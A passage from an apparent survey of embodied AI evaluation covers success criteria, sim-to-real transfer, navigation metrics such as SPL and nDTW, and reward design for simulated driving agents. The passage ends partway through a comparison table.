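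Wijmans and colleagues used this reward to train agents for 2.5 billion steps, which would take about 80 years at one step per second. The training took less than three days on 64 graphics processors. Their best agent reached 99.7 per cent of its goals in the validation buildings, with an SPL of 0.969, and 98.0 per cent in the contest's test buildings, with an SPL of 0.948. A year earlier, Anderson and colleagues had described PointGoal navigation in cluttered, unfamiliar buildings as beyond existing systems, and had expected an SPL of 0.5 to be a good result.

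Wijmans and colleagues also trained an agent with the position sensor but no camera. It did well on short routes, where it mostly had to face the goal and drive straight. On routes of 20 to 25 metres, which required vision, its SPL was only about 0.3, compared with 0.95 for an agent with a camera. The position sensor mattered just as much, since an agent with a colour camera but no position sensor had an SPL of 0 after 100 million steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion.

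### The same agents on a real robot

These results came from a simulator. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested whether an agent that beats another in Habitat also beats it in reality. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory, using three layouts of increasing difficulty. They scanned each layout and loaded the scans into Habitat to run the same test in both places.

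The researchers trained nine agents in other scanned buildings, for 500 million steps each. The agents differed in their cameras and in the simulator settings used for training. Each agent then drove five routes in each of the three arrangements, three times in simulation and three times on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, for a total of 405 runs of each kind. The real runs took about 6 minutes each, or 40.5 hours in total.

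A real robot has no ideal position sensor, so Kadian and colleagues fitted a laser scanner. They checked its position estimates with a measuring tape and found an average error of about 0.07 metres. The robot's wheel and motion sensors were off by 0.4 metres, twice the tolerance. The researchers used the laser's estimates both to guide the robot and to judge whether it had succeeded. A robot with a measured distance of 0.19 metres could easily have been 0.25 metres from the goal, so a single result close to the threshold is weak evidence of whether the robot stopped within it.

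To compare the two sets of results, Kadian and colleagues used the ordinary (Pearson) correlation across the nine agents. If sᵢ is agent i's average score in simulation, rᵢ is its average score in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all agents, the correlation is

Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²)

A correlation of 1 means that the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means that there is no such relationship. A simulator that overestimated every agent's score by the same amount would still have a correlation of 1.

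Under the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success rate. Of the 36 pairs of agents, 9 changed order by SPL between simulation and reality. Almost every agent had a success rate close to 100 per cent in simulation, so these rates were of little use for predicting real success rates, which varied widely.

### Sliding along walls

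Kadian and colleagues found that some of the difference came from how collisions worked. In Habitat, an agent that drove into a wall slid along it. Many simulators and video games work this way because it makes movement smoother for human players. The LoCoBot has bump sensors and stops when it touches something.

If an agent drives into a wall at 45 degrees and the simulator keeps only the part of the movement that runs along the wall, a step of 0.25 metres still moves the agent about 0.18 metres. The real robot doesn't move at all, and needs several more steps to turn away. Agents in the simulator learned to cut corners by sliding round obstacles.

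Neither the training reward nor the success test revealed the problem. The agent made real progress in geodesic distance, sliding let it avoid turning, and it did reach the goal and stop there. It exploited the simulator's physics, which allowed movements that a real robot can't make. The reward and the test weren't flawed in the way that the bicycle's reward was.

SPL even rewarded sliding, because Habitat measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end. When an agent slid round a corner, this line could pass through the obstacle and make the recorded path shorter than the shortest possible one. The maximum in the SPL formula then capped the score at 1, so the impossible route received a perfect score. Anderson and colleagues had suggested reporting contacts with obstacles alongside SPL, and such a count would probably have exposed the sliding much sooner.

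Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of simulator settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the motors. They changed only the simulated tests and kept the trained agents and the real results the same. The best combination had sliding off and no motor error, so it differed from the contest settings only in the sliding:

| Test settings | Correlation for success | Correlation for SPL | Pairs in a different order |
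|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on, no motor error | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 of 36 |
| Sliding off, no motor error | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 of 36 |

Nine agents is a small sample for a correlation. The usual 95 per cent intervals for the correlation in success are roughly −0.55 to 0.75 with sliding on and 0.41 to 0.97 with it off. Kadian and colleagues also chose the settings on the same data they used to report the improvement, which tends to exaggerate it. But the real robot doesn't slide, which was already a good reason to turn sliding off.

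The experiment gives weaker evidence on whether agents should train with sliding. In the laboratory, the three agents trained with sliding had an average SPL of 0.61 on the real robot, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it, although Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding fail disastrously in the real world. Those six also trained with simulated motor errors, so the difference may not be due to sliding alone, and the laboratory was only one room. In a larger set of scanned buildings, turning sliding off lowered the average SPL from 0.61 to 0.34 for the agents trained with it and from 0.63 to 0.46 for the others. The agents trained with sliding evidently relied on it more, but both groups benefited from it.

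### A setting that remained the default

Batra and colleagues report that Habitat's organisers turned sliding off for the object-search part of their 2020 contest. Other researchers adopted the new settings too. Truong, Chernova and Batra (2021), in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, also ended an episode after 40 collisions. Pandemic restrictions led them to use a second simulated environment instead of a real robot, and they cited the high correlation as a reason to trust simulated tests.

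But sliding remained Habitat's default, and some researchers continued to use it. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) studied image-goal navigation, in which a photograph shows the agent its goal. Two methods for this task, FGPrompt and DEBiT, had published success rates of 92 and 94 per cent. DEBiT first trains its vision system to compare images, while FGPrompt learns everything from the navigation reward, so the similar results suggested that DEBiT's extra training was hardly necessary.

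But FGPrompt's published code had sliding on and DEBiT's had it off. Monaci and colleagues trained agents of both designs under the same conditions:

| Design | Success with sliding | Success without sliding |
|---|---|---|
| FGPrompt | 83.6% | 31.7% |
| DEBiT | 90.5% | 81.7% |

Each agent was tested with the setting it had trained on, so the drop doesn't come from an unexpected change in the physics. The task is harder without sliding because an agent that hits a wall often gets stuck and has to turn to free itself. Monaci and colleagues also found that sliding harmed what the agents learned about comparing images, perhaps because an agent that can slide doesn't need to know the goal's direction as precisely.

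### Simpler physics and real success rates

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found that training in a less realistic simulator produced better navigation agents for real four-legged robots. They trained some agents in a detailed simulation that calculated the forces on each leg 240 times per second, and others in a simple one that moved the whole body to its next position once per second. They then tested both kinds on Spot, a commercial robot with its own walking software, in the lobby of an office building.

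| Training simulation | Real success rate | Close approaches to obstacles per run |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (Habitat) | 100% | 3.1 |
| Detailed (Habitat) | 40% | 41.2 |
| Detailed (iGibson, another simulator) | 67% | 12.9 |

Truong and colleagues give two explanations. The simple simulation is much faster, so its agents got about ten times as much practice in less than half the time. The agents trained in the detailed simulations also adapted to simulated leg movements that didn't match how Spot walks.

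These results are compatible with those of Kadian and colleagues. The simple simulation left out details that Spot's own software handles, such as leg movement, but it kept the robot in place if a movement would cause a collision. This made the simulated walls realistic in a way that mattered, because an error there would have given the agent a useful shortcut.

The 100 per cent success rate comes from 15 runs, in which three trained agents each drove the same five routes. Even if the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 78 per cent. The tolerance was 0.425 metres, more than twice that of the 2019 contest, and Spot's built-in collision avoidance stayed on. Truong and colleagues also judged success from Spot's own estimate of its position, so if that estimate drifted, the robot could stop in the wrong place and still pass.

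How well real robots do at this task depends on the building, the tolerance and how the robot determines its position, so no single figure describes it. In the LoCoBot experiments in *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (Bigazzi, 2023), agents trained in simulation could run on the robot without major redesign, but their performance dropped.

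## Finding objects and following instructions: where the success line is drawn

In PointGoal navigation, the tolerance is a circle around a known point, but a robot told to find a sofa isn't given a point. The success rule therefore has to specify whether distance is measured to the sofa's edge or its middle, whether the robot has to see the sofa, and whether any sofa will do. If the instruction is to go past the sofa and wait by the door, the robot's route may also matter.

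### What counts as finding a sofa

In object search, or ObjectNav, an agent receives a category such as "chair" and has to find one in an unfamiliar building. Batra and colleagues reasoned that a robot looks for an object in order to do something with it, so it should finish close enough to start. They recommend four conditions for success:

- The agent chooses to stop, as in PointGoal navigation.
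- It stands somewhere its body fits.
- It is within a set straight-line distance of the object's surface, with 1 metre as a starting value.
- The object is in the camera's view, even if only one pixel of it shows.

The last condition has a looser version, called oracle visibility, which only requires the agent to stop where it could see the object by turning or tilting its camera. This version suits tests of route finding, because another program can aim the camera afterwards.

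Any object of the right category counts as the goal, but SPL uses the shortest path to the nearest one. An agent that walks 12 metres to a chair when another was 3 metres away therefore succeeds but scores 0.25.

Two contests in 2020 turned these recommendations into different rules. In RoboTHOR, which used both simulated and real rooms, the object had to be in view and within 1 metre of the agent. Habitat's organisers instead listed "viewpoints" for each object, which were floor positions within 1 metre of it that met the oracle visibility condition. The agent had to stop within 0.1 metres of a viewpoint, measured along a path it could travel.

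Suppose a sofa 0.9 metres deep stands with its back against a wall 0.1 metres thick, and three agents stop near it. The first is in the next room, 0.3 metres from the wall. The second is 0.6 metres in front of the sofa but faces away from it. The third looks straight at the sofa from 1.5 metres away.

| Rule | Behind the wall | In front, facing away | 1.5 m away, facing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 m of the surface | Pass | Pass | Fail |
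| Within 1 m of the centre | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Within 1 m of the surface and in view | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Within 0.1 m of a viewpoint | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Within 1 m of a viewpoint | Fail | Pass | Pass |

No two rules give the same result for all three agents. The agent behind the wall is the closest to the sofa, at 0.4 metres from its surface, but would have to leave the room to reach it. Requiring a view of the sofa excludes this agent, and so does measuring distance to a viewpoint. Neither rule would exclude an agent that could see the sofa through a glass partition but couldn't reach it.

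### Tolerances of 0.1 metres and 1 metre

Most recent work on object search uses scanned homes from the HM3D collection, but papers describe its rules differently. According to *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (2026), an agent succeeds on the first version if it stops within 1.0 metre of the object, at a place from which the object can be viewed. *RTNav* (2026) gives a success distance of 0.10 metres for the same version. The paper describes this as the distance to the object, but it is presumably the distance to a viewpoint, because an agent with a radius of 0.18 metres, like the one in the paper, couldn't bring its centre that close to a sofa. If so, the two papers describe nearly the same rule.

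Other differences are real. *SuperNav* (2026) compares the rules behind several published systems, including some tested on OVON, a benchmark in the same homes with many more kinds of object. *LocalNav* (2026) also uses OVON. If viewpoints lie up to 1 metre from the object, as they did in the 2020 contest, the rules allow the following distances:

| Test | Allowed distance to a viewpoint | Greatest distance from the object |
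|---|---|---|
| HM3D version 1 in *RTNav* | 0.10 m | 1.10 m |
| HM3D version 2 in *RTNav*; ApexNav | 0.20 m | 1.20 m |
| OVON in *RTNav* and *LocalNav*; MTU3D | 0.25 m | 1.25 m |
| OVON in AstraNav-Memory and OmniNav; HM3D in WMNav and MSGNav | 1 m | 2 m |

For a small object in open space, the loosest rule accepts more than three times as much floor as the strictest.

The systems also differ in when the success test applies. ApexNav has to choose to stop, but WMNav and MSGNav don't, so an agent that never recognised the object can succeed by being near it when its run ends. On OVON, MTU3D's navigation loop continues for up to 500 actions, AstraNav-Memory's for 2,000 and OmniNav's for 4,000, so a higher success rate may come from having more time to search the house. *SuperNav* uses 120 OVON episodes, which gives a 50 per cent success rate a standard error of 4.6 points, while *RTNav* uses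 3,000, which reduces it to 0.9 points.

Even an agreed rule depends on the building being labelled correctly. *FOM-Nav* (2025) found that many agents failed on the second version of HM3D after reaching the right object, apparently because some viewpoints had the wrong height. Measuring only horizontal distance fixed this, but unless the program also checks the floor, it could count an agent directly above a viewpoint as successful, since the horizontal distance between them is zero. The same paper reports that the first version of HM3D and an older collection omit some correct objects from the list of goals, so an agent can find a real chair and still fail. *MarvisNav* (2026) lists some episodes in the second version of HM3D as invalid and recommends leaving them out.

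### Why instruction followers get 3 metres

Agents that follow directions usually get a much larger tolerance. In Room-to-Room (R2R), the standard dataset for this task, an agent receives instructions such as "Turn left, walk up the stairs. Enter the bathroom." The instructions average about 29 words. The agent succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the end of the described route.

A 3-metre tolerance made some sense in the original simulator, where the agent jumps between places where a camera took panoramic photographs. *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (Ilharco, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gives the tolerance as 1.33 times the average distance between neighbouring places, so neighbours are about 2.25 metres apart on average. An agent can therefore often stop one place too early and still pass. Many newer agents move in much smaller steps,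 but 3 metres is still typical, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026).

R2R's routes average about 9.5 metres in the buildings reserved for validation, and the shortest are 5 metres. The success threshold is nearly a third of that average, and an agent can easily be within it while on the wrong side of a doorway.

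Researchers often report a second figure, the oracle success rate. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2022) defines it as the share of runs in which any point on the agent's path is within the tolerance, much like success at any step in Ant Maze. The name refers to an imaginary adviser who tells the agent when to stop. The oracle rate can't be lower than the ordinary one, and a large gap suggests that the agent passes its goal without recognising it.

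An agent can also raise its oracle rate by wandering. *Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2021) reprints a leaderboard entry for the agent RCM, which had an oracle success rate of 96 per cent and an ordinary rate of 63 per cent. Its average path was 357.6 metres long, for routes of roughly 10 metres, and its SPL was 0.02. The long path probably comes from beam search, in which the agent explores many candidate routes before choosing one. Touring most of the building this way makes it easy to come within 3 metres of the goal at some point.

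### Directions that the score ignores

Every route in R2R is the shortest path between its ends, so an agent that ignores most of the instruction but guesses the destination usually gets full marks. *Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder dataset, Room-for-Room (R4R), made by joining pairs of R2R routes where one ends near the start of the other. The joined routes average about 20 metres, while the shortest paths between their ends average about 10. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that ignores the instruction and goes straight to the goal gets an SPL of 1.0, while one that follows the described route closely gets 0.17.

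They proposed a score called coverage weighted by length score (CLS). Each point on the described route is given a value of exp(−d/3), where d is its distance in metres from the nearest point on the agent's path, and coverage is the average of these values. The length score lowers the result if the agent's path is longer or shorter than expected for its coverage. In the same example, the agent that goes straight to the goal has a CLS of 0.23, and the one that follows the route has a CLS of 0.87.

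Coverage doesn't depend on the order in which the agent visits the points. Ilharco and colleagues therefore proposed normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW), which does:

nDTW = exp(−DTW / (|R| × tolerance))

Here |R| is the number of points on the described route. To compute DTW, those points are paired with points on the agent's path. Every point must be in at least one pair, the two starting points must be paired with each other, as must the two endpoints, and the pairing can't go backwards along either path. DTW is the smallest total distance between paired points that these rules allow. SDTW equals nDTW for successful runs and 0 for failures.

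For example, suppose corridors 4 metres long join four places, A, B, C and D, in a square. The instruction describes the long way from A to D, through B and C. An agent that goes directly from A to D skips B and C. The best pairing matches B with A and C with D, at 4 metres each, so DTW is 8 and nDTW is exp(−8/12), or 0.51.

| Agent's path | Success | SPL | nDTW | SDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
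| A, D | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

The shortcut ranks first by SPL and last by nDTW. Its nDTW score also depends on the tolerance, and would fall to 0.14 if the tolerance were 1 metre instead of 3.

### Training agents to keep to the route

Jain and colleagues also used CLS as a training reward, comparing an agent rewarded for getting closer to the goal with one rewarded for CLS and success. Two other groups later repeated the comparison with their own agents. Ilharco and colleagues used gains in nDTW as the route reward, and Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *BabyWalk*, used CLS. The results below are for R4R routes in unfamiliar buildings. The success rates for the original experiment come from a table in *Multimodal Attention Networks for Low-Level Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2019).

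| Experiment | Reward | Success rate | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Goal | 29% | 20.4% |
| Jain and colleagues | Route | 26% | 34.6% |
| Ilharco and colleagues | Goal | 28.7% | 33.4% |
| Ilharco and colleagues | Route | 28.5% | 35.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Goal | 28.7% | 36.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Route | 24.7% | 39.2% |

Route rewards improved CLS in every experiment but did not improve success in any of them. The CLS gain was 14 points in the original experiment but only 2 or 3 points in the others, mainly because their goal-rewarded agents kept to the route much better. The original goal-rewarded agent seems to have been unusually poor, since its CLS of 20.4 per cent is below the 22.3 per cent that Ilharco and colleagues measured for an agent moving at random.

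This also weakens another result. Jain and colleagues gave their trained agents only the last five words or punctuation marks of each instruction. The CLS of the route-rewarded agent fell from 34.6 to 25.3 per cent, so it had evidently been using the rest. The goal-rewarded agent stayed at exactly 20.4 per cent, but this doesn't prove that it ignored the directions, because it already scored no better than chance on this measure and its score had little room to fall.

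The benefit of a route reward may also depend on route length. Zhu and colleagues tested their R4R-trained agents on other datasets. The route-rewarded agent's CLS was about 7 points higher than the goal-rewarded agent's on routes made from three or four R2R paths, but 10 points lower on the short R2R routes.

Rewarding an agent for following the described route can help even when the agent only has to reach the goal, if that route is also the shortest. On R2R, Ilharco and colleagues found that such a reward raised SPL from 38.4 to 41.4 per cent, with almost no change in success. *A Recurrent Vision-and-Language BERT for Navigation* (2020) added an nDTW reward to a progress reward, which increased successes and shortened paths. The paper argues that agents trained on progress alone may learn long or even circular routes. However, an agent gains nothing by circling if the reward subtracts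 as much for moving away from the goal as it adds for moving closer.

### The case for counting arrivals

The simple success rate still has advantages over nDTW. Calculating it takes only the goal and the agent's final position, while nDTW requires a recorded route for every instruction. It is also easy to understand that a robot arrived on 51 trips out of 100, but an nDTW of 0.3 means little without other scores for comparison, such as the 0.185 that random movement gets on R4R.

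An agent can also succeed by any sensible route. Suppose the instruction in the square of corridors is only to go from A to C, and the recorded route passes through B. An agent that goes through D travels the same distance and also reaches C, but its nDTW is exp(−8/9), or 0.41, which is lower than the shortcut's score in the earlier example. Jain and colleagues designed CLS to give a perfect score only to the recorded route. That is reasonable if the speaker chose the route to keep the robot out of a nursery, but not if it was one of several acceptable routes.

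Human judgements don't settle which kind of instruction is more common. Ilharco and colleagues asked nine people to rank paths in 505 sets of five. SDTW matched their rankings better than the success rate did in 219 sets and worse in 16, and nDTW matched them better than CLS did in 162 sets and worse in 46. But the raters had to imagine that they had instructed the robot to take a particular path. People who only wanted the robot to reach the kitchen might have ranked the paths differently.

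On R4R, however, success alone is a weak test of following directions. Random movement succeeds in 13.7 per cent of episodes, compared with 5.1 per cent on R2R, probably because some joined routes end so close to where they began that an agent could succeed without moving.

### A robot that stops inside the door

Wang and colleagues tested two instruction-following systems on a real wheeled robot. One chooses waypoints and uses a panoramic camera and a laser scanner. The other chooses one small movement at a time using a single forward-facing camera. Both systems received the same 100 instructions, ten in each of ten places, including a library, a café and a garden.

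Besides ordinary and oracle success, they measured strict success, which also requires the final position to match the instruction's meaning. If a robot is told to stop once it is out of the door but stops just inside, it may be within 3 metres of the target, but it fails the strict test. Their success formulas use straight-line distance, which makes such cases more likely than if they measured distance along connected places, as Jain and colleagues do.

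| Measure | Waypoints | Small movements |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 66% | 61% |
| Success on the real robot | 51% | 22% |
| Strict success | 37% | 17% |
| Oracle success | 67% | 27% |
| Runs with a collision | 7% | 51% |

About a quarter of each system's ordinary successes ended in the wrong place by the strict test. The waypoint system also failed 16 runs in which it had come within 3 metres of the target. The success rate of 51 per cent therefore includes some runs in which the robot stopped in the wrong place and excludes others in which it got close enough but didn't stop.

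Success also depended on the type of instruction. Seventy of the instructions gave step-by-step directions like those in R2R, twenty stated an intention, such as being tired and wanting to go to the bed, and ten told the robot to turn back partway. The waypoint system succeeded on 35 per cent of the intentions and none of the instructions to turn back. That leaves 44 successes on the 70 step-by-step instructions, or 63 per cent, which is close to its simulated result. The other system succeeded on only about 21 per cent of the step-by-step instructions, so the unusual instructions explain little of its drop from simulation. Collisions explain much of the drop, because each run ended at the first one. Wang and colleagues caution that the systems had different sensors, so the comparison doesn't show that choosing waypoints is better in itself.

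Strict success is closer to what the person giving the instruction wants, but someone has to judge every run. The ordinary success rate takes much less work to measure in a simulator, where a program can score thousands of runs overnight.

### Answering without arriving

In embodied question answering, an agent explores a building and then answers questions about it. Testers often use the share of correct answers as their only measure of the whole process of navigating, looking and remembering. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) checked how much of that process a correct answer requires.

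A small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, controlled an agent in 200 simulated episodes, each with a target object to find. The model then answered four multiple-choice questions per episode about things along a reference route to the target, such as which room held the kettle. The agent travelled 1.03 metres on average and never reached a target, but the model still answered 45.5 per cent of the 800 questions correctly.

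| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 33.0% |
| The answer choices | 39.0% |
| The question, the choices and the name of the target's room | 45.4% |
| The question, the choices and images from its own run | 45.5% |
| The question, the choices and images from the reference route | 57.4% |

On average, the model was no more accurate with images from the agent's own exploration than without images, because gains on some types of question cancelled out losses on others. With the images, accuracy fell from 57.5 to 40.7 per cent on questions about whether something existed, but rose from 36.3 to 61.8 per cent on questions about whether something had gone out of view.

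The 12-point gain from the reference route is a less reliable measure of what the agent missed. When questions asked how many rooms the robot had entered, the number of images supplied equalled the correct answer in 69 of 116 cases, so a model could score 59.5 per cent on them by counting images. These questions account for about two fifths of the gain. Another error would have reduced the gain, because some questions about disappearing objects came without the later image that showed the object gone.

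The agent never arrived at its target, partly because of the test's rules. A run ended after eight consecutive steps without a change of position, even if the agent was turning. At 30 degrees per turn, a full look around takes 12 steps, so the run would have ended before the agent completed one. This rule ended 172 of the 200 runs. The prompt also told the model to finish when it could see an object of the target's type, but success required one particular object to be within 1.5 metres and to fill at least 0.5 per cent of the image. An agent that saw a sink across the room and finished, as instructed, would have failed.

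A larger model might explore much better, but readers couldn't tell that from its answer score alone. Garg and colleagues recommend separately reporting arrivals, the share of questions answered, and accuracy on each type of question, alongside the same model's score without images.

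## Simulated drivers: goals, crashes and traffic rules

A simulated car can hit other cars, leave the road or run a red light. In many driving simulators, a serious crash also ends the episode. The designer has to decide how many points to deduct for a crash. If the deduction is too small, a car may score higher by crashing than by driving safely.

### When crashing is the cheaper choice

Suppose a car's reward at each step is minus its distance to the goal. One car crashes after 5 steps, about 10 metres from the goal, and loses about 50 points. Another drives for 30 steps at an average distance of 5 metres, arrives safely and loses 150. Crashing therefore gives a higher total reward unless the designer adds a crash penalty of more than about 100 points.

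That figure assumes the car can already drive. A beginner that stays 10 metres from the goal for a whole 200-step episode loses 2,000 points, and crashing after 5 steps reduces that loss by 1,950. A penalty of 150 would deter the skilled driver but not the beginner, which may learn to crash before it learns to drive.

If every reward is positive, the car has no incentive to crash early, but it can collect more reward by waiting just short of the goal than by arriving, as with Point Maze's exponential reward. A progress reward avoids both problems, at least without discounting, because the car gains nothing by ending the episode early or by waiting. Potential-based shaping also avoids both if the potential is zero wherever an episode terminates.

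A published reward for city driving had a similar fault, scoring a crash far above standing still. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, estimated its totals for a 1-kilometre route. A car that arrives earns about 550 points, one that crashes halfway earns 175, and one that never moves loses 3,711, mainly because it is penalised at every step for being slower than the desired speed. The crash penalty was 50 points, and it would have to be about 3,940 before crashing scored worse than standing still.

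### Eight checks for a reward

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 of them in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors. They proposed eight checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, but failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Question for the designer | Result in the review |
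|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward include advice on how to drive, without a guarantee that the advice is harmless? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping |
| Order of preference | Does a trip that people consider worse earn more? | 7 of 9 rewards paid more for crashing than for staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How many crashes per kilometre would still make driving worthwhile? | All 9 tolerated far too many |
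| Loopholes | Does the reward encourage bad behaviour seen in trained agents? | One mild case, a racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes | Does the reward ignore something that matters, such as passenger comfort? | Not counted |
| Double counting | Do two terms measure the same outcome, such as crash damage and repair costs? | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the reward until the agent behaved well? | All 8 teams that described their process |
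| Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out the reward, discount factor, step length or ending conditions? | 9 of 10 papers |

Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail used shaping, but none separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it could change the best policy. The shaping terms included rewards for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes. These terms often encourage good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

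Even a simple reward for progress can rank trips badly. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always drops passengers off halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both make the same average progress, but most commuters would prefer the second.

### How many crashes a reward tolerates

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway with one that stays parked. One of the seven rewards that favoured the crash came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Another came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. That reward gave 1 point per metre of progress and, according to Knox and colleagues, subtracted 0.00002 points for total damage to the car, as much as it gave for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

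The third check turns the same comparison into a number. One of the two rewards that passed the second check was for crossing an intersection. It gave 1 point for arriving, deducted 10 for a collision and deducted 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing earns 0.8 points in total, waiting until time runs out earns −1, and crashing halfway earns −10.1. If p is the share of crossings that succeed, driving and waiting are equally good when

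0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so this reward makes driving worthwhile even with a collision every 0.11 kilometres. Raising the penalty from 10 points to about 90,000 would lower the limit to one collision per 1,000 kilometres.

The strictest of the nine rewards allowed about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often. Their calculations leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. In the intersection example, discounting by 0.99 per step raises the limit only from about five successful crossings per crash to about seven.

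If the penalty for crashing is very large, an agent that crashes often early in training may correctly learn that it should not drive, and then never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent policy, or with a small penalty that rises to its proper value as the agent improves, but they did not test either remedy.

### Cars that disappear at the goal

Newer systems often train by self-play, in which many copies of one policy learn by driving together in the same scene. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine-second traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each car's goal is the final recorded position of the corresponding real vehicle.

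A car earns 1 point for coming within 2 metres of its goal and loses 0.75 each time it collides or leaves the road. A collision does not end the episode, but reaching the goal removes the car from the scene, so it has no need to brake there and can't block other traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues chose to remove cars at their goals because it is unclear what a car should do after arriving.

By Knox and colleagues' third check, this reward is extremely tolerant of crashes. Without discounting, a car that hits something once and still arrives earns 0.25 points, more than it would earn by staying parked. Even if every crash prevented arrival, driving would be worthwhile with a success rate of only 43 per cent. But the trained cars rarely crashed. In 10,000 new scenes, an average of 99.81 per cent of cars reached their goals, 0.44 per cent collided and 0.31 per cent left the road.

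The likely reason is that a car usually gives up very little by avoiding a crash, so even a small penalty is enough to deter one. A reward's risk tolerance is the highest risk it makes worth taking, and it matters most when safety conflicts with arriving. The failures fit this explanation. Cars with distant goals collided more often because they tried to squeeze past others before the nine seconds ran out.

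These averages also somewhat overstate the cars' reliability, because many cars start right beside their goals and only have to stay there. Among cars that had to drive more than 2 metres, 99.40 per cent reached their goals, 0.5 per cent collided and 0.6 per cent left the road. Cornelisse and colleagues count a scene as solved only if every car arrives without colliding or leaving the road, and according to their results section, 896 of the 10,000 scenes failed this test. Even with an independent failure chance of only 0.9 per cent per car, about 9 per cent of ten-car scenes would contain a failure.

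Cornelisse and colleagues also compare their collision rule with alternatives. Under their rule, an untrained car can collect many penalties before it first reaches a goal, so it may learn to freeze unless the training makes it explore enough. If the simulator instead removes crashed cars without a penalty, a car that crashes loses only its chance to reach the goal. This avoids freezing, but the cars may get little practice in situations beyond the places where untrained cars crash.

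### Gigaflow and the length of a red light

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play on a much larger scale. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users on a map. They used it to train one policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in under ten days, with eight graphics processors.

The reward's nine terms cover reaching waypoints and the final goal, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, forward speed, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and time. The program draws random weights for each agent and shows them to it, so a single policy learns many driving styles. The program also varies the goal radius, which determines how precisely an agent has to follow its route.

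Discounting gives an agent a reason to run red lights, because waiting delays every later reward. Gigaflow's training steps last 0.3 seconds, so with γ = 0.99, for example, a 10-second wait reduces the value of a 1-point reward at the goal by about 0.28, and a one-minute wait reduces it by about 0.87. A 0.5-point penalty for running the light would therefore make it worth waiting 10 seconds but not a minute. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to 10 seconds in training for this reason. In tests, the policy also waited at much longer lights. They attribute this to the policy reacting only to the current situation.

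The policy beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks without training on any of their recorded or scripted scenarios. When it drove among copies of itself, it averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the two figures are not directly comparable. In the simulation, every agent used the same policy with weights that put safety first, and the researchers reduced the random disturbances used in training.

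The benchmarks also define good driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a vehicle. The nuPlan benchmark, which uses recorded traffic, does not penalise running red lights, but it rewards progress and penalises hard braking, so a car can raise its score by running one.

Later work addresses other limits of the method. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow trained only on synthetic maps and gave all road users the same kind of dynamics. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, pedestrians and cyclists separate dynamics, rewards and goals. According to *SPACeR* (2025), agents that maximise such rewards may drive in ways people can't predict, so it adds a reward for resembling human drivers.

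### A replication in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built a similar system for Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it in a real car. They trained on a detailed map with 436 kilometres of lanes. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it passes within a set tolerance, which is chosen at random between 1 and 3 metres. They tested with the loosest tolerance, 3 metres. Lanes are about 3.4 metres wide, so at that tolerance a car could collect a waypoint while driving mostly in the next lane.

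They trained two small networks. One, called Deep Sets, summarises the surrounding objects by taking maximum values, while the other is a Transformer, which can compare each object with every other. On CARLA's test routes, both scored far below Gigaflow:

| Routes | Measure | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
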